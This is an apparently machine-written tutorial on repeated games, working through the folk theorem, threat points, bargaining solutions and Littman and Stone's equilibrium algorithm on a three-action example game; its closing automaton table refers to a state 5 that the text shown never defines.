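# Computing and enforcing fair cooperative outcomes in repeated games

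## Repeated games, threats and enforceable outcomes

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision again and again. In each round, every player chooses a move, sees what the others chose and receives a payoff that depends on everyone's moves. Game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent choices, uses repeated games to model firms that set prices every month, countries that share a border, farmers who graze animals on a common pasture and, more recently, computer programs that deal with one another or with people.

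Repetition gives players something to threaten each other with. A trader who cheats a regular customer, unlike one who cheats a stranger, risks losing future business. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) described repetition as an enforcement mechanism that lets players hold each other to outcomes that would otherwise require a contract and a court. Using this mechanism takes computation, some of it hard. A player has to determine which outcomes threats can sustain, choose one that the partner might accept as fair, and work out how to respond if the partner deviates.

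### A small game, played once

The stage game is the game played in each round. It consists of the players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. In the example below, two players each choose A, B or R, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 8, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
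| **Row plays B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays R** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two partners have two possible joint projects. Project A is worth a lot to the row player and a little to the column player, project B is better for the column player, and R means refusing to deal.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The outcome (B,B) is an equilibrium because either player would drop to 0 by switching. So is (R,R), because once one player refuses, the other gets 0 whatever it does. But (A,A) is not an equilibrium, because the column player can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to B, which reduces the row player's payoff from 8 to 0.

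Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, and they then care about their expected payoff. Randomising adds no further equilibria to this game. If the row player gives A or B any positive probability, the column player's best reply is B, and the row player's best reply to B is B. Refusing for certain is a best reply for the row player only if the column player also refuses for certain. So two self-interested players who meet once end up at (2,4) or (0,0) and cannot obtain the 8.

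### From one round to many

Two rounds are enough to sustain (A,A). Suppose the players plan to play (A,A) today and (B,B) tomorrow, but to play (R,R) tomorrow if either deviates from A today. The column player gets 2 + 4 = 6 by following the plan and 3 + 0 = 3 by deviating today for one extra point. The threat is credible because (R,R) is an equilibrium of the stage game, so neither player can gain by deviating from it alone.

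This works because the stage game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the players can make their later choice between them depend on earlier behaviour. In many games, players have no such choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it whatever happened earlier, so no threat about that round can influence the one before it, and cooperation unravels back to the start. Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*, gives this unravelling as the reason for studying games that never end ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). He concedes that an infinite horizon is unrealistic, but treats it as an approximation to a relationship with no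 foreseeable end.

A strategy in a repeated game prescribes a move after every possible history of earlier rounds. The example game has nine outcomes per round, so ten rounds have 9¹⁰ possible histories, about 3.5 billion. Each further round multiplies that number by nine, so a table with a move for each history would soon exceed any computer's memory. Programs can avoid such a table by representing strategies as finite automata, as Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013) do in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, a survey written with artificial agents in mind. Each automaton has a handful of states, a move for each state, and a rule for choosing the next state based on the current one and the moves all players just made.

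To compare strategies, a player needs a way of turning an endless stream of payoffs into one number. The average payoff is the long-run mean per round,

lim (1/T)(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T) as T grows,

with every round counting equally. (Where the running mean never settles down, theorists take the lowest level to which it keeps returning.) Any finite stretch of rounds has no effect on this number. A player could lose a million in the first week and its average payoff would be the same, a feature that Rubinstein counted as a drawback. He preferred to rank one stream above another when its running total eventually pulls ahead for good.

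The discounted payoff weighs early rounds more heavily. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, it equals

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …),

where the factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as the stage game's payoffs. A δ near 1 describes a patient player. Economists usually read δ as a taste for having things sooner. Burkov and Chaib-draa point out that one can equally read it as the probability that the game goes on for another round, which they find more natural for machines, since a machine always has some chance of breaking down.

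### What players can reach, and what others can force on them

Players who rotate among the stage game's outcomes can reach average payoffs that no single outcome gives. Alternating between (A,A) and (B,B) yields (5,3). Playing (A,A) in two rounds out of three and (B,B) in the third yields 6 for the row player and 8/3 for the column player. The feasible payoffs are all the average payoffs that such rotations can produce. On a graph, they fill the smallest convex shape containing the stage game's payoffs. In the example, this shape is a quadrilateral with corners at (0,0), (8,2), (2,4) and (0,3).

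Rotation requires coordination, which raises the players' average payoffs. If each player instead tossed its own coin every round to choose between A and B, they would miscoordinate half the time and average only 2.5 and 2.25.

A feasible combination is Pareto efficient if no other feasible combination gives one player more without giving another less. In the example, the efficient combinations lie on the straight edge from (8,2) to (2,4). Turn-taking gives (5,3), which is on that edge, while the coin-tossers' combination lies well inside it.

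The other quantity a player needs to know is how badly it can fare if its partner turns hostile. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as possible to what they are doing:

vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of [ max over player i's actions of uᵢ ].

The others' strategies here include mixed ones, which often makes the value lower, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) note in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Suppose a player earns 1 for correctly guessing which side of a coin the opponent has hidden, and 0 for a wrong guess. The player can earn 1 every time against an opponent who always hides heads, but an opponent who flips the coin limits the player to an average of 1/2.

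The threat point is the list of all players' minimax values. In the example game, either player can hold the other to 0 by playing R, without randomising. The table contains no negative payoffs, so neither player can be held below 0, and the threat point is (0,0).

### The folk theorem

The central result about repeated games connects feasible payoffs with the threat point. For players who care about their average payoff, it runs as follows:

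*A payoff combination is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game exactly when it is feasible and gives every player at least its minimax value.*

Such combinations are the enforceable payoffs. The proof is short, and it is constructive, in that it describes the strategies which do the enforcing.

Suppose a feasible combination of payoffs gives each player at least its minimax value. Because it is feasible, some schedule of outcomes produces it on average. Suppose also that every player keeps to this schedule as long as everyone else has, and that if one player leaves it, the others hold that player to its minimax value from then on. A player who leaves the schedule may do very well in that round, but one round has no weight in the long-run average, and in every later round the player can expect at most its minimax value. It therefore cannot raise its average by deviating.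 Each player keeps to the schedule only because of what it expects the others to do, not because of a binding contract.

Conversely, no equilibrium can leave a player with less than its minimax value, because the player could always switch to playing, in each round, a best reply to the mixture of actions the others are about to play.

When the players take turns in the example game, only the column player is tempted to deviate, because it could get 3 instead of 2 in every (A,A) round. If the row player responds by playing R forever, the column player's average payoff falls from 3 to 0.

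This argument has a weakness, because Nash equilibrium requires a threat to deter but does not require that the player making it would want to carry it out. In Aumann's example, Rowena can divide some money evenly, 10 each, or take 100 and leave Colin 1. Colin can cancel the division, in which case both get nothing. In the repeated game, Colin can threaten to cancel forever if Rowena is ever greedy, and a patient Rowena who believes him will divide evenly. But if she is greedy anyway, Colin has to give up his 1 in every remaining round just to keep his word.

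A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats. It is a combination of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those in which someone has already deviated. With average payoffs, this stricter requirement does not eliminate many of the enforceable outcomes, because the players can punish a deviator just long enough to cancel the gain and then return to the schedule. They can also treat anyone who fails to punish as a deviator. Each punishment lasts a finite number of rounds, so the punisher's losses do not affect their long-run average.

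In the example game this repair is hardly necessary, because mutual refusal, (R,R), is an equilibrium of the stage game and neither player gives up anything by taking part in it. One round of punishment is also long enough. A column player who takes the extra point at every opportunity, and is punished with one round of (R,R) each time, receives 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. That averages 1.5 per round, compared with 3 for taking turns as agreed. The arrangement fits in an automaton with three states: play (A,A), play (B,B), and play (R,R) once before starting again.

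The folk theorem got its name because nobody could say who first thought of it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), several theorists in the 1950s had conjectured that rational players could cooperate if a game went on long enough. Aumann gave the first precise and general proof in 1959, in a version that also guards against joint deviations by groups. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, considered players who discount the future and threaten to revert forever to an equilibrium of the stage game. If the players are patient enough, this threat sustains any feasible outcome that everyone prefers to that equilibrium. In the example game, with (R,R) as the fallback, his theorem covers every feasible combination in which both players get more than 0. It covers fewer outcomes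 than the folk theorem in games where every stage-game equilibrium gives players more than their minimax values.

In *Long-Term Competition*, written in 1976 and published in 1994, Aumann and Shapley proved the subgame-perfect version of the folk theorem for players who do not discount. Rubinstein independently reached a similar result at about the same time. Their punishments can grow longer with each successive failure to punish, which does not work if players give distant rounds little weight. Fudenberg and Maskin solved this problem for two patient players by having both minimax each other for a fixed number of rounds, restarting the count after any further deviation.

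### Too many equilibria, and no method for finding one

The folk theorem is very permissive. No payoff in the example game lies below the threat point, so every outcome in the four-sided figure is enforceable, including the bad ones. Perpetual refusal is an equilibrium. Another equilibrium has the row player choosing A forever and the column player choosing B forever, so that the row player gets nothing and the column player gets 3 a round. If the row player objects, the column player refuses to deal, and the row player's average is still 0. Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, distinguishes the claim that repetition enables cooperation, which the theorem proves, from the much stronger claim that repetition brings cooperation about. He mentions one result of the stronger kind, for two-player games of common interest in which the players have limited memories and occasionally act out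 of character. The example game is not one of common interest, because the players disagree about which outcome is best.

Requiring threats to be credible doesn't narrow the set of equilibria much either, as Rubinstein observed. Requiring efficiency narrows it more, leaving only the edge from (8,2) to (2,4). Along that edge the players' interests are directly opposed, and the row player gains three points for every point the column player gives up. Fairness criteria can pick out a single outcome on the edge, but different criteria pick different outcomes. Thomas Schelling, who shared the 2005 prize with Aumann, doubted that formal reasoning alone could predict where people would settle. He thought they often coordinate on whatever stands out to both of them, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences quotes his view that experimental psychology can contribute here.

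The proof also assumes that the players already have a suitable schedule and know how to minimax one another. Both are easy to find in a three-by-three table, but in a game with thousands of actions they have to be computed. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) study how hard this is in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*. With two players, the minimax values are easy to compute because one can treat the game as zero-sum, as if the opponent's only aim were to keep the player's payoff down, and efficient methods exist for solving zero-sum games. With a third player, this method no longer works.

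Finding the best reply to a partner can be harder than choosing a target outcome for both players. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, consider players who care about average payoffs and use no randomisation. They prove that whenever a two-player game lets some player earn more than its minimax value, there is a strategy a computer can follow that has a best reply, but no best reply that a computer can play. The example game meets this condition because the row player can earn 8 and has a minimax value of 0. A program therefore cannot count on finding the best reply to every partner. It has a better chance of succeeding if it chooses an enforceable outcome itself and gives the partner a reason to go along.

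## Five candidate targets in one unequal game

An agent must choose a target before it can hold its partner to it. In the example game, the efficient candidates all lie on the edge between (8,2) and (2,4), and the players can reach any point on it by dividing their rounds between project A and project B. If they spend a share t of the rounds at (A,A) and the rest at (B,B), the row player averages 8t + 2(1 − t) = 2 + 6t and the column player averages 2t + 4(1 − t) = 4 − 2t, so choosing a target on this edge means choosing t. Because the threat point is (0,0), each player's advantage equals its payoff.

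### Working out the targets

The egalitarian solution maximizes the smaller of the two players' advantages. As t rises, the row player's payoff rises and the column player's falls, so the smaller payoff is largest where the two are equal. Setting 2 + 6t = 4 − 2t gives t = 1/4, and both players get 3.5. In *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, Munoz de Cote and Littman chose this point as their program's target, but noted that other points, such as Nash's, can also be justified.

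Strict alternation means t = 1/2, which gives (5,3). The schedule doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs, so it would be the same if project A were worth 800 to the row player.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of their best possible payoffs. The row player's best payoff is 8 and the column player's is 4, so the condition is (2 + 6t)/8 = (4 − 2t)/4. Multiplying by 8 gives 2 + 6t = 8 − 4t, so t = 3/5 and the payoffs are (5.6, 2.8), which is 70% of each player's best.

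The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the players' advantages, (2 + 6t)(4 − 2t) = 8 + 20t − 12t². The product's slope, 20 − 24t, reaches zero at t = 5/6, where the row player gets 7 and the column player gets 7/3, or about 2.33. The maximum falls there because the row player's percentage gain equals the column player's percentage loss. Along the edge, the row player gains 0.3 whenever the column player gives up 0.1. At (5, 3), that is a 6% gain for a 3.3% loss, so the product grows. At (7, 2.33), both changes are about 4.3%, and moving further in the row player's favour would reduce the column player's advantage by a larger percentage than it increased the row player's.

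Finally, the players could aim for the largest total. Their payoffs add up to 6 + 4t, which is largest at t = 1. They would play (A,A) in every round and get (8,2).

| Target | Condition | t | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | equal advantages | 1/4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Strict alternation | equal numbers of rounds | 1/2 | 5 | 3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | equal fractions of each player's best | 3/5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
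| Nash bargaining | largest product of advantages | 5/6 | 7 | 2.33 |
| Largest total | largest sum of payoffs | 1 | 8 | 2 |

### The axioms behind three of the solutions

The formula for the Nash solution looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, began with conditions, or axioms, that he thought any agreement between two rational bargainers should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. In modern terms there are four:

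- Efficiency: no feasible outcome is better for both players.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, the players get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of a player's payoffs does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the agreed outcome is still available, it remains the agreement.

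His proof is short enough to carry out on the example game. If we measure the row player's payoffs in units of 7 and the column player's in units of 7/3, the point (7, 7/3) becomes (1,1), and the ends of the edge become (8/7, 6/7) and (2/7, 12/7). The coordinates of each end add up to 2, so the whole edge lies on the line x + y = 2. We then enlarge the set of feasible payoffs to the triangle with corners (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2). This triangle is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry leave (1,1) as the only possible agreement. When we remove the added options, (1,1) is still available, so by independence it remains the agreement. Scale invariance then lets us convert it back to (7, 7/3).

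In the original units, the enlarged triangle extends to (14,0). The Nash solution is therefore the same as it would be if the row player could get as much as 14, although it can get no more than 8. Critics of the independence axiom object to this because they think a player's highest possible payoff should affect what it gets.

Suppose an outside rule caps project A at five rounds in every six. The Nash target stays at t = 5/6, which the rule still allows. The row player's best payoff drops from 8 to 7, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky condition becomes (2 + 6t)/7 = (4 − 2t)/4, which gives t = 10/19, or about 0.53. The row player does worse because it can no longer reach payoffs that the players would not have chosen anyway. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether one sees those payoffs as part of its bargaining position. The 2025 paper's *weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* is a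 compromise that requires consistent choices only when each player's best payoff stays the same, so it does not apply here.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept the axioms of efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with a monotonicity condition. Only their solution satisfies all four axioms. Under the monotonicity condition, a player should not end up worse off if it can now get at least as much as before for every payoff to its partner, and the partner's best payoff stays the same.

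The Nash solution violates this condition in the example game. If the column player's payoff at (A,A) rises from 2 to 2.2 and nothing else changes, the product of advantages becomes (2 + 6t)(4 − 1.8t), which is largest at t = 17/18. The column player then gets 2.3 instead of 2.33, even though project A has become better for it, because the Nash solution now calls for more rounds of project A. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the column player's payoff rises from 2.8 to about 2.88. A column player that expected the Nash solution would have a reason to conceal the improvement.

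No solution can satisfy all five conditions. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* considers rules that respond to lost options no more strongly than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does. It proves that any such rule that also meets two mild conditions must give each player at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs. In the example game, this limits t to values from 3/5 to 5/6, which excludes strict alternation because it gives the row player only 5.

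The egalitarian solution, which Rachmilevitch credits to Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, satisfies both independence and monotonicity. It also satisfies strong monotonicity, which requires that new options never hurt anyone, because adding options never lowers the highest payoff that both players can have at once. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not strongly monotonic, because lifting the cap on project A in the earlier example would lower the column player's payoff from about 2.95 to 2.8. But the egalitarian solution is not scale invariant, because strong monotonicity and scale invariance are incompatible in Nash's setting, as *Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement* notes.

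### What happens when the units change

Halving all the row player's payoffs makes (A,A) worth (4,2) and (B,B) worth (1,4), so the payoffs along the edge become (1 + 3t, 4 − 2t). The product of advantages halves at every t, so it still peaks at t = 5/6. The row player's best payoff also halves, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky fractions don't change and t stays at 3/5. But the egalitarian condition becomes 1 + 3t = 4 − 2t, and its solution moves from t = 1/4 to t = 3/5.

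Cutting the row player's payoffs to a quarter of their original size has a larger effect. (A,A) is then worth (2,2) and (B,B) is worth (0.5, 4). The egalitarian target becomes project A in every round, while the largest total is now 4.5, from project B in every round. These two targets started near opposite ends of the edge and have now switched ends.

| Target | t, original payoffs | t, row payoffs halved | t, row payoffs quartered |
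|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 1/4 | 3/5 | 1 |
| Strict alternation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Nash bargaining | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Largest total | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether this is a defect depends on what the numbers stand for. In the theory that Nash used, a payoff is a utility, a number that summarises how a person chooses between gambles. The row player's payoffs of 8 and 2 mean it is indifferent between project B for certain and a one-in-four chance of project A with refusal otherwise, because 8 × 1/4 = 2. Payoffs of 4 and 1 describe the same indifference. No choice by the row player could show which pair is right, so the two tables describe the same person. Yet an egalitarian agent would give that person project A in a quarter of the rounds under one table and three fifths under the other.

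Nash illustrated his solution with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter small goods such as a whip, a pen and a knife. In his solution, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Nash chose each man's units arbitrarily, so these numbers don't show that Bill got the better deal. If changing each person's units separately doesn't affect a solution, economists usually take the solution to involve no comparison of utilities between people, as the Institute for New Economic Thinking essay *Thirteen ways to split a cake* explains.

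The egalitarian solution does need such a comparison, as its proponents acknowledge. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, describe it as equal compensation for cooperating, in utilities that can be compared between people. If the payoffs are dollars or points in an experiment, the comparison has a clear meaning, although equal dollars may not bring equal satisfaction. If the payoffs are private utilities, somebody has to decide how many of one player's units are worth one of the other's. A row player that knows its partner is egalitarian also has a reason to understate its payoffs. Reporting half their true size would move the target from t = 1/4 to t = 3/5 and raise the row player's true payoff from 3.5 to 5.6.

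Scale invariance guarantees only that the Nash solution stays the same when the unit or zero point of a player's payoffs changes. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, imagines the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over the tariff t that the country will charge on imports from the Union. If the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the country's is t, the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2. Doubling the Union's payoffs leaves the tariff at 1/2. But if the country dislikes risk, so that its payoff is the square root of t, the tariff falls to 1/3, and the more cautious party does worse, which some would not call fair.

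Much of the disagreement between the solutions disappears with a common currency. Suppose the example game's payoffs are in dollars, both players value each dollar equally, and they can make side payments. They would play (A,A) for a total of 10, and the row player would pay the column player 3 each round. Both the Nash and the egalitarian solutions then give (5,5).

### Where the threat point comes from

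All these calculations measured advantages from (0,0). Suppose instead that the players would get (a,b) if cooperation broke down. Every point (x,y) on the edge satisfies x + 3y = 14, and the product (x − a)(y − b) is largest where x − a = 3(y − b). Substituting 14 − x for 3y and solving for x gives the row player's payoff under the Nash solution:

x = 7 + (a − 3b)/2,

as long as the result lies on the edge. The row player benefits from a high breakdown payoff for itself and a low one for its partner. The partner's counts three times as much because of the slope of the edge.

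Programs that use the folk theorem, such as the one by Munoz de Cote and Littman, commonly take the minimax values as the threat point. These values are well defined, but each is calculated separately, on the assumption that the opponent is trying to minimize that player's payoff. There may therefore be no single outcome in which both players get their minimax values.

A one-shot equilibrium is a more natural forecast of what would happen if the players stopped cooperating, but a game may have several. In the example game, mutual refusal gives (0,0), which leaves the targets unchanged. If the fallback is instead (B,B), which gives (2,4), the column player already has its best payoff and cannot gain from a deal. The egalitarian, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash targets are then all at t = 0. Although (2,4) is a better fallback for the row player than (0,0), the row player does worse bargaining from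 it because the column player no longer loses anything if bargaining fails.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, made the disagreement point part of the game. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, describe his procedure as having two stages. First, each player declares a threat, which is the strategy it will use if negotiations fail, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. Then the players agree on an efficient outcome and share the gains over that point fairly. Both know how the second stage will go, so each chooses its threat for its effect on the final agreement.

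In the example game, the row player wants a − 3b in the formula above to be as large as possible and the column player wants it as small as possible, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game. Either player can guarantee itself a value of 0 or better by declaring R. So both threaten to refuse, the disagreement point is (0,0), and the agreement is again (7, 2.33).

Variable threats can also lead to a different result from minimax threats, as Kohlberg and Neyman show with this game, in which the players can make side payments:

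| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The feasible payoffs are symmetric, and both players have a minimax value of 0. With minimax threats, each player would therefore get 1.5, half the maximum total of 3. But if the row player chooses Top, it finishes one point ahead whatever the column player does, and the column player has no comparable move. The variable-threat solution preserves this one-point lead, giving the row player 2 and the column player 1.

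A simple formula divides the payoffs in two-player games with side payments. Let s be the largest total in the table, and let d be the value of the zero-sum game in which the row player tries to maximise their own payoff minus the column player's, and the column player tries to minimise it. The row player gets (s + d)/2 and the column player gets (s − d)/2. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) derives the same result by splitting every game into a competitive part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and a cooperative part, in which both receive the same payoff. The sum of the two parts' values is the "coco value", short for cooperative-competitive, and a computer can find it in polynomial time. In the paper's example, the outcome with the largest total is (600, 80). The cooperative part is worth 340 to each player, and the competitive part is worth 100 to the row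 player and −100 to the column player. The row player therefore pays the column player 160, leaving them with 440 and 240.

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, report that all the major variable-threat solutions coincide in two-player games with complete information and side payments. This agreement supports the formula, but it depends on the side payments. For games without them, Kohlberg and Neyman use a method due to Lloyd Shapley. One rescales the players' payoffs, applies the formula as though they could make side payments, and accepts the result only if they can reach it without any. In the example game, the right scale multiplies the column player's payoffs by three. The largest total is then 14, refusal keeps the difference at 0, and each player gets 7 rescaled points. In the original units that is (7, 2.33), which the players can reach by rotating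 between the projects.

### Rewarding the power to hurt

When minimax values are the threat point, a player can gain just by becoming able to harm the other. Suppose the row player acquires a fourth action, H, which gives the column player −2 and the row player −8, whatever the column player does. The efficient edge does not change, but the column player's minimax value falls from 0 to −2, while the row player's stays at 0. With the threat point at (0, −2), the egalitarian target moves from t = 1/4 to t = 1/2, the Kalai–Smorodinsky target from 3/5 to 9/13, and the Nash target from 5/6 to 1. The row player gains under all three solutions without ever having to play H, and it is hard to describe the resulting division as fair to the column player.

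One reply is that bargaining solutions need not be fair in that sense. Kıbrıs says a solution can be read either as a description of the agreement bargainers will reach or as what a good arbitrator would prescribe. A description should include threats, since people take them into account. Kohlberg and Neyman, in *Cooperative strategic games*, similarly present their value as an estimate of what a player's position is worth, including the player's ability to threaten others. This reply holds for descriptions, but an agent that tells its partner a target is fair is making the arbitrator's claim, and cannot defend it with a theory of bargaining power.

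Variable threats offer a partial remedy because they take into account how much a threat hurts the player who makes it. They discourage threats that would hurt that player badly, but still reward those that would hurt it only slightly. If the row player threatened H, the disagreement point would be (−8,−2), and a − 3b would equal −8 + 6 = −2. That is worse for the row player than the 0 it can get by refusing, so it would not make the threat, and the Nash target would stay at t = 5/6. If H reduced the row player's payoff by only 1, the threat would benefit the row player.

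They also require each player to carry out its threat if negotiations fail, even when it would rather not. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) find that this is much less of a problem in repeated games where players can sign contracts than in Nash's original one-shot setting.

A more direct answer is to measure fairness from what each player would get if both walked away, instead of from the minimax values, and to keep the minimax strategies for punishing deviations. The minimax values still determine which outcomes the players can enforce, whatever the fairness rule. In the game with H, walking away still gives (0,0), so all five targets stay where they were and remain enforceable. Nash's 1950 theory already used this kind of baseline, because Nash limited it to situations in which neither person can affect the other without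 the other's consent. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide what walking away means, which is easy when one of the actions is a refusal to deal and much harder for two countries that share a river.

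## Littman and Stone's algorithm for two-player repeated games

*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) turns the proof of the folk theorem into a procedure for two players who care about their average payoffs. The procedure computes the schedule and the punishments from the payoff table. Littman and Stone (2003) presented an earlier version under the same title at a conference on electronic commerce.

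The algorithm takes the payoff table as input and runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits needed to write the table down. It computes the threats first, because they determine which targets the players can enforce.

### Computing the threats

Holding a partner to its minimax value means solving a zero-sum game in the partner's payoffs. Suppose the row player wants to punish the column player. It gives each of its actions i a probability xᵢ, and the column player responds with whichever action j pays it most. The row player's task is then to

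minimise z, subject to Σᵢ xᵢ u₂(i, j) ≤ z for every column action j,

where the probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Each constraint limits what one of the column player's actions can earn, so the smallest possible z is the column player's minimax value, v₂. This is a linear program, a problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear, and computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time.

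The probabilities that solve this program are the row player's attack strategy. Solving the same zero-sum game for the column player gives its defence strategy, which guarantees it at least v₂ whatever the row player does. A second zero-sum game, which uses the row player's payoffs, gives v₁ along with an attack strategy for the column player and a defence strategy for the row player.

In the example game, the constraints on the row player's attack are 2x_A ≤ z for the column player's action A, 3x_A + 4x_B ≤ z for B, and 0 ≤ z for R. The smallest possible z is 0, which the row player can reach only if x_A = x_B = 0, so its attack strategy is to always refuse (R). The column player's attack strategy is also R, and the threat point is (0,0).

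### Searching for a target

The target should give both players a positive advantage. If any feasible point does so, the algorithm can find one by checking only single outcomes and mixtures of two outcomes. This is because we can start from any feasible point where both advantages are positive and raise both players' payoffs by equal amounts until we reach the boundary of the feasible set, which reduces neither advantage. The boundary consists of straight edges, each joining two outcomes of the stage game, so the new point is a mixture of at most two outcomes.

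The example game has nine outcomes and 36 pairs of outcomes. A game with 100 actions per player has 10,000 outcomes and about 50 million pairs, which a computer can still check one by one.

The calculation for each pair is short. Suppose one outcome gives the players advantages a₁ and a₂, the other gives them b₁ and b₂, and the players spend a share t of their rounds at the first outcome. Their average advantages are equal when

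t = (b₂ − b₁) / [(a₁ − a₂) + (b₂ − b₁)].

For (A,A) and (B,B), this gives t = 2/(6 + 2) = 1/4, the egalitarian target of the previous section. To find the egalitarian solution, a program keeps the best point it has found across all single outcomes and pairs. To find the Nash bargaining solution instead, it can run the same search with a different formula for t.

Finding just any equilibrium takes less work. Conitzer's lecture slides, *Repeated games*, describe a shortcut in which the players rotate through the outcomes in the proportions that their two defence strategies would produce, and punish any deviation forever. Both players then average at least their minimax values, so the folk theorem applies and no search is necessary. But no payoff in the example game is negative, so refusal is as good a defence strategy as any other, and the shortcut can have the players repeat (R,R) forever.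 Conitzer says that Littman and Stone's algorithm is more complicated but finds a "nicer" equilibrium that is also subgame-perfect.

### When no target benefits both players

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so no feasible point gives both players a positive advantage. Munoz de Cote and Littman's later version of the algorithm, which handles games with changing states, returns the two defence strategies in this case and lets the players compete. These strategies form an equilibrium here because a strategy that protects one player's payoff also holds down the other's.

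Outside zero-sum games, the two defence strategies may not be an equilibrium. Suppose the column player gets 0 whatever happens. The row player can play safe and get 0, or gamble and get 1 if the column player chooses Left and −1 if it chooses Right. Playing safe is the row player's defence strategy. The column player is indifferent, so Left can be its defence strategy. But if the column player chooses Left, the row player does better by gambling.

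Letting the row player switch strategies fixes this in every game without mutual gains. Suppose both players start with their defence strategies and the row player can do better by changing its own. After it switches to its best reply, it gets more than its minimax value. The column player is still playing its defence strategy, so it gets at least its minimax value. It cannot get more, because then both players would exceed their minimax values, which is impossible in a game without mutual gains. If the column player could also gain by switching, the players could spend most rounds at the current strategies and a few at the column player's new one, and both would average more than their minimax values, which is again impossible. So neither player can gain by switching, and they can repeat these strategies forever without threatening each other.

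### Schedules and counters

When there is a target, the algorithm turns the share t into a schedule. If t = 1/4, the players can play A once and B three times, then repeat. If the payoffs are whole numbers or fractions, t is a fraction too, and its denominator gives the length of a schedule that produces the target exactly.

The length of this schedule can grow exponentially with the length of the input. Suppose project A gave the row player a payoff of 1,000,000 instead of 8. The formula for the egalitarian target then gives t = 2/1,000,000, so the players would play A once and B 499,999 times. The payoff table is only six digits longer, but the schedule has grown from four rounds to 500,000. Each further zero makes the schedule ten times as long, so a program that wrote it out round by round could not finish in polynomial time.

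Littman and Stone express their equilibrium strategies succinctly, as finite automata. A counter lets an automaton stay small even when its schedule is long. The automaton then needs only a state that plays A, a state that plays B, and a 19-bit number that records how many rounds of B remain, rather than a separate state for each of the 500,000 rounds.

### How long to punish

The players can return to the schedule once a punishment has cancelled the gain from deviating, so they need to know how many rounds that takes.

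Let g be the most that a player can gain in one round by leaving the schedule, and let a be its advantage at the target. During the punishment phase, the player averages at most its minimax value, so each round of punishment costs it at least a compared with its average payoff under the schedule. With ℓ rounds of punishment, deviating does not pay as long as

ℓ × a ≥ g.

The players can therefore find the length of the punishment by dividing g by a and rounding up. If a player has an advantage of only 0.001 and could gain 10 by deviating, the punishment has to last 10,000 rounds, and the automaton needs a second counter to track it.

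This formula assumes that the schedule pauses during the punishment and then resumes where it left off. If the schedule restarted instead, a player could deviate to skip the rounds it likes least. In the game where project A gives the row player 1,000,000, the row player could collect that payoff, deviate in the next round, go through one round of refusal and then return to A. It would average about 333,333 a round instead of 4.

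With the original payoffs, the egalitarian schedule is A, B, B, B. As with strict alternation, the only temptation is the column player's extra point in the A round. So g = 1, the column player's advantage is 3.5, and one round of R is more than enough. Both players can use the same automaton:

| State | Move | Next state if both made this move | Next state otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 5 |
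| 2 | B | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | B | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1 |
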